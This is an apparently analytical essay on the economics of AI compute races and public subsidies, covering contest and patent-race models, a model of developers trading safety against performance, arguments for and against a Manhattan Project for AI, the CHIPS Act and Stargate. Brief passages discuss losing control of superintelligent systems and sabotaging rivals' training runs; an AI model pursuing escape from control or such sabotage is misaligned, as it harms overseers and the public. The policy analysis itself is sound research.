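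Effort also depends on how much each side values winning. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that when the underdog values the prize more, both sides make more effort. When the favourite values it more, the favourite makes more effort and the underdog makes less. Geoffrey Miller predicted in 2022 that the export controls would convince Beijing of AI's importance. If he was right, the underdog would value the prize more, and in this model both sides would make more effort.

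However, Tullock's formula overstates the chances of small efforts. It gives any spending some chance of winning, but half the effort needed to build a working fab produces no fab. Under the formula, a state that valued winning at $790 billion would spend about $143 billion and win 24% of the time, a probability far above the sceptic's 2022 forecasts for a leading Chinese fab.

### When the larger effort always wins

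In an all-pay auction, both sides again lose what they spend, but whoever makes the larger effort wins for certain. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) points out that a side with higher costs behaves like one that values the prize less. With costs 3.2 times as high, the weaker side acts as if winning were worth 31% of V.

Neither side can settle on a fixed amount. If the stronger side always spent 10% of V, the weaker side could win the whole prize by spending just over 32%. The stronger side would then want to raise its spending slightly, and so on. But the weaker side will never spend more than V, so the stronger side can guarantee a win by spending 31% of V.

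In equilibrium, the stronger side therefore spends a random amount between zero and 31% of V, with every amount equally likely. The weaker side stays out about 69% of the time. When it enters, it spends half of V on average and wins half the time, so it wins about 16% of all contests. On average, the weaker side gains nothing and the stronger side gains 69% of V. Governments don't set their chip budgets at random, but their rivals may be about this unsure of what they will do.

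| Weaker side's cost per unit of effort | Tullock: wins | Tullock: spends | Tullock: gains | All-pay: stays out | All-pay: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the rival's | 40% | 24% of V | 16% of V | 33% | 33% |
| 2 times | 33% | 22% of V | 11% of V | 50% | 25% |
| 3.2 times | 24% | 18% of V | 6% of V | 69% | 16% |
| 10 times | 9% | 8% of V | 0.8% of V | 90% | 5% |

Both contests are versions of one model, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort raised to some power. A power of 1 gives Tullock's basic contest. As the power rises without limit, the model approaches the other contest, in which the larger effort is certain to win. A low power helps the weaker side, which, with a power of one half and the same cost ratio of 3.2, wins 36% of the time, spends under 12% of V and makes an average net gain of 24% of V.

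The right power for AI probably depends on the prize. Extra compute improves a model slowly, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the operations, so the side with less compute has some chance of building the better model. The market for AI services is also split among many models. But in some military uses a small lead may be decisive, as the British hacking test suggested.

The value of second place matters in both contests. If the runner-up in AI gets 80% of what the winner gets, V is only 20% of the winner's reward. The weaker side in the Tullock contest should then spend 3.6% of that reward, instead of the 18% it should spend if second place were worth nothing. A state that can copy the leader's models six months later may be in this position.

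But when several states want second place, they have to compete for it. According to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*, only the strongest contestant expects a gain when there is one prize, but the two strongest do when there are two identical prizes. So a state with no hope of beating the United States might still have reason to spend money on staying ahead of everyone else.

### Races that last for years

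Both contests so far have a single round, whereas a chip race lasts for years and each side can see roughly how the other is doing. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that even a tiny head start can make a rival give up. They assumed that the race would be profitable for one firm but not if two firms both ran to the end, and that the follower could never become the favourite.

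As both firms gain experience, the leader is the first to reach the point where it would break even with its rival still in the race. After that the leader will certainly continue, so the follower faces a loss if it stays, and quits. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower does best to quit at the start. This holds even when discovery is partly luck and the follower's chance is almost as good as the leader's.

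Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. They also showed that the side that starts closer to the finish does not necessarily win, because the outcome also depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. China could therefore be behind in chips and still outlast its rivals if it cared much more about winning.

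The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. In a two-stage race described by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower that gets lucky and finishes the first stage early becomes the favourite, and the former leader may quit. In AI, a lab with fewer chips might be the first to find an important new training method, though it would have to use the method before others copied it.

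A follower can also catch up in a version of the race where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Suppose the prize is worth 10, taking one step in a period costs 1 and taking two costs 3, and the leader needs one more step while the follower needs two. If the leader takes only one step, a follower that takes two can tie and win half the time. The leader guards against this by taking two steps 40% of the time, and the follower quits 60% of the time. The follower wins 12% of such races and gains nothing on average.

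A follower that is two or more steps behind quits at once. As the delay before rivals see each other's progress gets shorter, even a follower one step behind gives up. This gives a lagging state a reason to hide its progress, as China has tried to do with its EUV project in Shenzhen.

Risk can also keep a follower in the race. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), contestants can take gambles that might move them far ahead or far back. A follower that isn't too far behind stays in, hoping that one of these gambles will let it catch up. If the gambles' outcomes vary less, the older result holds again, and a small lead is enough to make the follower quit.

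SMIC is more than one generation of chips behind the leaders, but it hasn't quit the race. China may be hoping for a breakthrough that lets it overtake them, but a state that wants insurance against a blockade benefits from having a less advanced fab even if it never wins.

Spending to catch up can also provoke a response from the leader. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. A subsidy that brings a follower close to the leader is therefore likely to raise the follower's chance of winning by less than it would if the leader didn't react.

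### Subsidising a national firm

A government may want a share of a profitable world market more than first place in a race. Brander and Spencer (1985), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed how a subsidy could make a country richer in this case. When only a few firms compete, they sell at prices well above the cost of making another unit. If a government pays its own firm to produce more, the foreign firm expects lower prices and produces less, so the subsidised firm takes over some of its rival's profits.

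In a simple example, two identical firms from different countries sell to a third country, and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by $1. Without subsidies, each firm sells 10 units at $10 above cost and earns $100. If one government pays its firm $7.50 a unit, the subsidy that maximises its country's net earnings, the firm sells 15 units and the rival sells 7.5. Both now sell at $7.50 above cost. After paying for the subsidy, the first country earns $112.50 and the other earns $56.25.

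But the other government can do the same. When each chooses its best subsidy in response to the other's, both pay $6 a unit. Each firm sells 12 units at $6 above cost, and each country earns $72 after paying for its subsidy, less than the $100 it would earn if neither government subsidised. The buyers in the third country gain from the lower price.

Spencer and Brander, in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, had reached a similar conclusion about research subsidies in 1983. In their model, each government sets its subsidy before the firms decide how much to invest, so it can change how much its own firm can credibly commit to investing. Each government has a reason to subsidise, but when both do, both countries end up worse off than if they had agreed not to.

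The argument works only if the subsidised firm can produce more. Huawei and SMIC are already short of capacity, so paying Huawei for each chip it sold would do little to push Nvidia out of foreign markets. Building more fabs could, but only years later. The argument applies better to AI services that American and Chinese companies both sell abroad, at least where those companies have chips to spare.

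Brander and Spencer count only profits and the cost of subsidies. A state might accept a smaller profit in exchange for military strength or a secure supply of chips. It might also be wrong about which industry will have large profits to capture.

### Cheaper compute and the risk of disaster

In the contests above, one side loses only because the other wins. AI could also cause a disaster that harms both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added this danger to a Tullock contest and studied what happens when compute gets cheaper. Each developer buys compute and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safer:

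performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A developer's safety is its odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable.

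If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. The doubling raises that chance to about 83% if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 77% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if θ is greater than α / β, and less safe if θ is smaller. A subsidy that makes compute cheaper for everyone has the opposite effect.

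Subsidising only one developer gives a different result. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one brings the risk close to zero. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer fears its rival, and it can spend its subsidised compute on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If a more capable system is worth more even without a rival, the favoured developer may keep pursuing performance.

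Jensen and colleagues also compared moderate subsidies for unequal developers. When safety gets considerably harder with capability, which they think is the more likely case, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because narrowing the gap makes both more willing to neglect safety. When safety gets harder still (a very high θ), giving no subsidy is safest in their example. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can also make the race less safe, because the rival may neglect safety to keep up.

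These results count against a weaker state's hope of making AI safer by catching up, because its subsidy is likely to narrow the gap. A very large subsidy for one side might work if a neutral body handed it out, but the United States and China each support their own developers. If both governments make compute cheaper, the result is closer to the case of equal developers, where the effect on safety depends on θ, and nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI.

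Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of parameter values, so their results are patterns across those cases and haven't been proved to hold in general. The model has only one round, developers can't enter or quit, and the loser gets nothing.

Drew Fudenberg, who had worked on the 1983 patent race, has since studied a race in which both sides can stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology that could destroy them both, and neither can restart once it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could also be states, such as the United States and China. Each firm weighs how fast further development raises its profits against the risk of disaster. If development raises all future profits by 8% a year, a firm whose rival has stopped will continue when the yearly risk is 5% but stop when it is 10%.

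If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes past the point where a firm would stop if an equally advanced rival had just stopped. If they find out only after a delay, each firm would like the other to stop first, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. In one version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, both race until the disaster happens, even if both are willing to stop.

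A government that convinces its rivals it will pay whatever it costs may make them believe this. If the danger is real, some of the money would be better spent on ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

### When a compute subsidy repays its cost

Many compute subsidies have more modest aims. Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year in compute vouchers, which cover up to half of a company's costs, and Beijing's city government offers 100 million yuan and covers up to 30%, according to Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. Shenzhen's budget is about $75 million. If compute rents for $2 a chip-hour and the city pays half, the vouchers would subsidise about 75 million chip-hours a year, or about 8,600 chips running constantly. That could help many small companies but would do little to help win a race for the best model.

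Qian and colleagues model one company that owns a general AI model and two competing firms, such as sellers of AI legal assistants, that adapt it for their customers. Adapting the model takes computing power, which the owner supplies for a fee, and data, which each firm must first clean. If the government pays part of the owner's compute costs, the owner lowers the fee. The firms then use more data, their products improve and customers always benefit.

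The benefit of a compute subsidy doesn't always exceed its cost, partly because the government also pays for compute that firms would have used anyway. Suppose firms would have used 80 million yuan's worth, and a 50% subsidy raises this to 100 million. The government pays 50 million yuan for 20 million yuan's worth of extra compute.

In the model, a subsidy can repay its cost only if

c_F + 2 × c_V < ĉ

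where c_F measures how expensive the computing is, c_V measures how expensive it is to clean the data, and ĉ is a threshold that depends on how strongly the two firms compete. The share of costs that the government covers must also stay below a limit. Beyond it, the firms adapt their models so heavily that the extra benefit to customers no longer justifies the expense. One passage of the paper recommends subsidies when costs are high, but the formal result supports them only when costs are low.

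If compute is too expensive or the data too hard to prepare, even a generous subsidy improves the products too little to be worth the money. As compute gets cheaper, the same subsidy can become worthwhile. A city might therefore do better to wait a few years, or to help firms prepare their data first.

The owner of the general model always earns more from the subsidy. The firms that adapt it may earn less if computing is expensive, because the owner can charge them more to run the finished product and they have to prepare more data. If the owner is foreign, some of the public money leaves the country.

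Qian and colleagues compare the subsidy only with the benefit to customers. Their model has no rival state, no military use of AI and no risk of disaster, so it can help a city design vouchers but can't justify a crash programme. It also leaves out knowledge that spreads to firms outside the programme, which could make a subsidy worthwhile even when the subsidy fails their test.

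## The United States: a crash programme or support for private firms

In economic models of unequal races, the stronger side has no reason to spend without limit, because more money gains it very little once its rival can't profitably catch up. The United States is the stronger side in AI, with several times China's compute and companies that keep adding to it. Some believers in scaling expect or want the government to take charge and make this lead overwhelming. Others think private firms are already buying the compute, and that officials should mainly help them build faster.

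### A Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known case for a crash programme is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner self-published in June 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that he now runs a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, so he has a financial stake in his forecasts.

*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, extrapolates a trend in which the compute used for the largest training runs roughly triples every year.

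| Year | Largest cluster, in Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The 2030 cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, about a fifth of all the electricity the United States generates. Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of American output. By his count the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4%. (The Manhattan Project's whole cost was nearer 1% of output, but it was spread over several years.)

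In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take control of the US effort to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, strict vetting of staff and guarded data centres. If spies can copy the finished model, the money spent on training it also helps the rival. He found it absurd that a chief executive might command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also doubted that competing labs would slow down when their safety tests gave ambiguous results, but thought a single project with a clear lead could wait a few months.

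Aschenbrenner thought the labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with the government dealing with the companies much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. The army would not necessarily employ the researchers. Congress would supply trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presented all this mainly as a forecast, and expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was after Einstein's 1939 letter to the president, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research.

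In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the top of its 32 recommendations. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The recommendation included no budget or deadline. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The rating would get an AI project its electrical transformers sooner, but it wouldn't increase the supply, so other customers would wait longer.

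Taking over the labs would not solve the problem of spies either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and secure such a programme, concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also found that moving the supply chains home would take years.

Aschenbrenner's own figures make a weak case for a subsidy. He wrote that the companies building the largest clusters were short of power, land and permits, and did not seem to be limited by willingness to spend. He proposed powering the 100-gigawatt cluster with natural gas. Forty rigs drilling three wells a month each would finish the necessary 1,200 wells in ten months, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the price of the cluster. He called the obstacles "entirely self-made" and wanted exemptions from environmental review and access to federal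 land, both of which a government can provide at little cost.

Companies have since started to build much of this themselves. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana, and that American developers had more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in the pipeline. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about scaling and military competition as believable, but denies that they lead to a government takeover. That seems right, since the armed forces have long relied on private companies for aircraft, satellites and software. The argument about spies is stronger, but Washington could demand better security, and even fund it, without paying for companies' chips.

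### Why the race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply by accepting the racers' beliefs. They suppose that superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also suppose that governments know this and care most about survival.

An advantage that decisive would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because China would not be at America's mercy if it could still retaliate. If Beijing saw this coming, it would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The United States could not keep such a large project secret for long, since it would need conspicuous amounts of power and equipment. China might hold off if its spies could follow the work closely enough to copy it, but then the American lead would disappear.

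Katzke and Futerman also argue that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because if progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or intervene. But sudden progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a race takes people and money away from that work. Even a perfectly controlled system would give a handful of Americans power over everyone else in the country, so a project meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

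They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

The threshold is low because, in the example, being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If a state that held back alone got −20 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 72%. If a lone racer got more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, as in the classic prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint therefore depends on the danger being great enough to make even winning much less valuable.

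*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could bring states to a moratorium on superintelligence. It also describes a situation in which the United States would rationally build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

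None of this rules out subsidies for ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman say that a state can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and that inspectors could tell the two apart. In practice the same chips serve both purposes, and Beijing may not believe that a ten-gigawatt cluster is for ordinary commercial software. The argument against racing is also weaker if AI brings only a moderate military advantage, but a crash programme would then be harder to justify.

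Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected deterrence to partly substitute for an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argued that a state could stop a rival's bid for dominance by corrupting its training runs, hacking its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice it and respond, but they wanted the United States to make AI chips at home in case China invaded Taiwan.

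If they are right, sabotage belongs in the cost-benefit calculation. If a rival has an even chance of wrecking a $1 trillion cluster before it is useful, the expected benefit is halved while the price stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but expects it to slow AI down rather than stop it. It also warns that if both sides protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only missiles are left as a threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Such a war would also cut off most of the chips on which the American lead depends.

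### Cowen's case against nationalisation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wants the United States to win the race and thinks that nationalising the labs would make it lose. The Free Press published his column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" in March 2026, with a subtitle warning that America's enemies would not slow down on AI. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that private companies built the strongest models and that governments have generally failed when they tried to scale up advanced software.

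Cowen thinks private AI firms already face some government oversight. In *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), a passage from his Free Press column posted on Marginal Revolution, he writes that Congress has passed no explicit regulation of the large general models, but that older liability laws and a few state laws still apply, and the main AI companies keep the national security establishment informed of their progress. He calls this "off the books" soft regulation. It gives officials early warning without the expense of running a lab, but it depends on the companies' goodwill, and voters can't easily find out what the officials have asked for.

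*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, proposes nearly the opposite. If investors gave up on the two companies, the government would turn them into national labs under democratic control. The post points out that a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. That may be a good reason for investors to leave, but it would also be a problem for the government, which might get the chips and staff cheaply but would then have to pay for a new model every few months.

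### What the CHIPS Act has built

Congress divided the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion into $39 billion for building and equipping factories, $11 billion for research, $2 billion for defence electronics, and the rest for training and international projects. The Commerce Department negotiated each grant separately and paid it out as the company met agreed milestones.

| Company | Grant | Progress |
|---|---|---|
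| Intel | $7.9 billion | Began production on its newest process in Arizona in 2025, but delayed its Ohio fab to 2030 or later |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | First Arizona fab in volume production since late 2024 |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | Expected its first new Idaho fab to start producing memory in 2027 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Postponed its new Texas fab from 2024 to 2026 |

TSMC's fab is the clearest success, but TSMC had announced it two years before Congress passed the act. The grant covered about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend on three fabs. In March 2025 the company promised another $100 billion without a new grant, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. Its largest customers are American, which gave it another reason to build there. The grant probably helped to turn one fab into three, but nobody can say how much it helped.

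The act's tax credit may turn out to be the larger subsidy. It began at 25% of a chipmaker's investment, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025 for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. If half of TSMC's planned $165 billion qualified at the higher rate, the credit would be worth about $29 billion, more than four times the grant.

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that TSMC had made the first wafer for its Blackwell AI chips in Arizona. The finished wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of the island would have stopped these chips too. Aschenbrenner had given this problem a low priority. He compared foreign chip factories to foreign uranium mines, and foreign AI data centres to nuclear weapons built and stored abroad. Given the cost of American fabs, he would have put the data centres at home and relied more on Japan and South Korea for the chips.

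Intel's troubles led the government to intervene further. In August 2025 the government took 433 million new shares, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips. Washington had therefore already promised Intel almost all of the money. The deal also released Intel from most of the milestones attached to its grants, which gave the government less control over what the company would build.

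The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes federal stakes in AI firms and says that the administration's existing equity deals lack clear legal authority. It wants the government to regulate and leave investment to the market. A government that regulates Intel's rivals, buys chips for the army and owns a tenth of Intel has an obvious conflict of interest. However, the stake lets taxpayers share in the gains if Intel recovers, which a grant would not have done.

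### Stargate and federal land

On 21 January 2025 President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American AI data centres over four years. The money was to come from private investors and lenders. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the planned spending at roughly $100 billion a year, about the same share of today's economy as the Manhattan Project took in its peak year.

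Washington has helped mainly with land, permits and electricity. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres and power plants. An executive order that month directed agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. In November the department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

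Congress also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once, instead of over about six years. At a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 6%, this is worth around $2 billion for every $100 billion spent on servers.

### Does public money add compute?

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they planned to invest about $500 billion between them that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. That is more than nine times the CHIPS Act's entire budget.

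Apricitas Economics' *America's $1T AI Gamble* uses a broader measure and puts American investment in data centres, computers and software at over $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5% of GDP. Three-quarters of this is software, much of which has little to do with AI, so the total doesn't show that Aschenbrenner's forecast of $1 trillion a year came true early.

With private spending this large, most of a subsidy could go on chips that companies would have bought anyway, a problem that also limits compute vouchers. If a 10% subsidy raised companies' spending from $500 billion to $520 billion, the government would pay $52 billion for $20 billion of extra investment.

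Some of that extra $20 billion would disappear into higher prices, because the factories that make AI chips and memory can't expand quickly. For a small subsidy that covers a share s of the price, the number of chips sold rises by about

s × (e_s × e_d) / (e_s + e_d)

where e_s is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which buyers raise their orders when it falls by 1%. With e_d at 1 and e_s at only 0.2, a 10% subsidy adds 1.7% to the number of chips and raises the sellers' price by 8.3%. Most of the money goes to Nvidia and its suppliers. If suppliers have had time to build new factories and e_s is 2, the same subsidy adds 6.7%.

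A subsidy for American buyers alone could still bring more chips to the United States by helping those buyers outbid foreign ones. But export controls already keep most of the best chips out of China, so the extra chips would come largely from buyers in places like Britain, Germany and Japan. The subsidy would therefore do little to widen America's lead over China, and it would annoy the allies whose machines and materials that lead depends on.

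Public money adds most where private companies cannot or will not remove a shortage themselves. A transmission line that serves a whole region is a good example, because no single data centre operator wants to pay for it. Faster permits may add even more at almost no cost to the budget, though people may end up living near gas turbines that regulators did not examine properly.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks the big AI companies use the race to ask for favours. It says they want ambitious and unconditional government support to reach AGI before China, and present any limit on their power as a threat to national security. It adds that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. Japan's experience supports this up to a point, because its government got five rival chipmakers to share basic research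 and left them to compete over products. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) also objects to the metaphor, arguing that an arms race turns a technology with wide economic uses into a contest that one country can win only if another loses.

These critics don't show that compute is unimportant. Their better argument is that a company that would have built the data centre anyway has little claim to public money. If a government still pays, it could at least ask for something in return, such as computing time for universities or access for safety testers.

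### Who pays if the boom ends?

In late 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the 35% tax credit for chipmakers to AI data centres and servers. A week later, in November, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. After an outcry she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any leading lab that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

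A federal loan guarantee exposes taxpayers to losses even though the government pays nothing when it signs. Suppose an AI company would pay 9% a year to borrow $100 billion, and a guarantee lowers the rate to 5%, saving it $4 billion a year. If the company has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year, and its used chips would cover only 40% of the debt, taxpayers would lose $60 billion in a default, or an average of $3 billion a year.

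AI companies have borrowed far more since then. The Bank of England warned that this debt was adding to the risks in the world's financial system, Reuters reported in late November 2026. The largest cloud companies were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then uses the money to buy its chips. If several companies depend on each other like this, one company's failure can spread to the rest.

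Larger debts would make it harder for a government to keep a promise like Sacks's. Lenders who expect a rescue will also accept lower interest rates now, so an unspoken guarantee can subsidise compute before any vote on a subsidy.

Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, goes further and argues that scaling must fail and that the data centre bubble, with $5 trillion of investment planned for 2026 to 2030, will burst. The technical half of this forecast looks wrong so far, because models have improved faster since he wrote it. But investors can lose money on a technology that works. British investors put a sum equal to about 40% of a year's output into railways in the 1840s, and many of them lost heavily even though the railways worked. The country kept the railways for a century, but AI chips are out of date within a few years, so a state that rescued an AI company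 would inherit a much less durable asset.

### Fabs and the speed of AI

One argument is that chip factories are a poor way to win an AI race, whether AI's effects come quickly or slowly. A fab funded in 2027 might reach volume production in 2031 or 2032, which would be too late to matter if AI decides the balance of power by 2029. If AI instead adds a few per cent to economic growth over decades, other countries will have time to buy, rent or copy it, and the countries that use it best will gain most, wherever the chips come from.

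The argument is weakest if AI becomes decisive after a new fab opens. Someone might give a 30% chance that AI becomes decisive before 2031, a 40% chance that it does so during the following decade, and a 30% chance that it never gives anyone a decisive lead. A new fab could then affect the race only in the second case. Chips would matter in that case even if both sides had equally good models, because a country with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many AI agents. But since the fab would not affect the race in the other 60% of cases, someone with these beliefs should cut its expected contribution by more than half.

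Insurance is a better reason to build fabs in the United States. If the chance of a blockade or war that stops Taiwan's exports is 2% a year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. TSMC has said that around 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will eventually be in Arizona. If Taiwan's exports stopped, the world would be very short of chips, but the United States would still have some, provided it could also package them. This insurance would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and it would protect carmakers and hospitals as well as AI labs.

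### Does private compute belong to the state?

National comparisons of compute count a chip in a Microsoft data centre as American power, but the Pentagon found in 2026 that it could not always use that power as it liked. Intelligence officials were already using Anthropic's model Claude to interpret data and plan operations, according to TBPN Digest. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work.

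The courts have disagreed about this. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

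The government showed that it could punish a supplier, but doing so meant giving up one of the best models in the world. It could do without that model because other American labs were willing to work with the government. Competition between several labs may therefore give a government more dependable access to AI than a stake in one of them. Competition also limits what any lab can demand, since a customer that dislikes one lab's conditions can switch to another.

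Aschenbrenner might see the dispute as proof that private executives should not decide how the military uses AI. Katzke and Futerman's fear of concentrated power suggests instead that a company able to refuse is one of the few remaining checks on a government with very capable AI. That check might matter because, as the political scientist Mounk has described, the laws against mass surveillance have not changed but no longer achieve their purpose now that technology has made such surveillance so much easier. If the government had already owned the labs, nobody outside it would have been in a position to ask for assurances.

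### A proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a version of the loss that scaling laws predict.

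Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI, but he had doubts about perplexity as a measure. It misses much of what makes a model capable, and developers could manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which improves models in ways that perplexity does not capture.

Once a lab reached a limit like this, it could not use subsidised chips to train a stronger model until it had shown that its safeguards worked. It could still use them to serve more customers or to test those safeguards. Public money for safety research might then get the lab past the limit sooner than money for another data centre.

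The proposal is addressed to labs, and an agreement among American labs would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months, so an American lab that paused at a limit for eight months could lose its whole lead unless the Chinese labs had also agreed to stop at that limit.

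## The European Union and the United Kingdom

The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would not yet affect any European-owned lab, because none is close enough to the frontier. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it and supplies its chips. The EU's economy is about as large as China's and two-thirds the size of America's, yet the EU has less than 5% of the world's advanced AI compute. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. If the scaling hypothesis is right, neither the EU nor Britain can expect to build the best models soon. Both are still spending public money on compute, and whether that makes sense depends on what they want the compute for.

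### The EU's AI factories

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC JU, which it runs with national governments. In 2024 those governments amended its founding regulation so that it could also set up AI factories, which give start-ups, small firms and researchers time on a public supercomputer and help them use it. There are 19 in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026).

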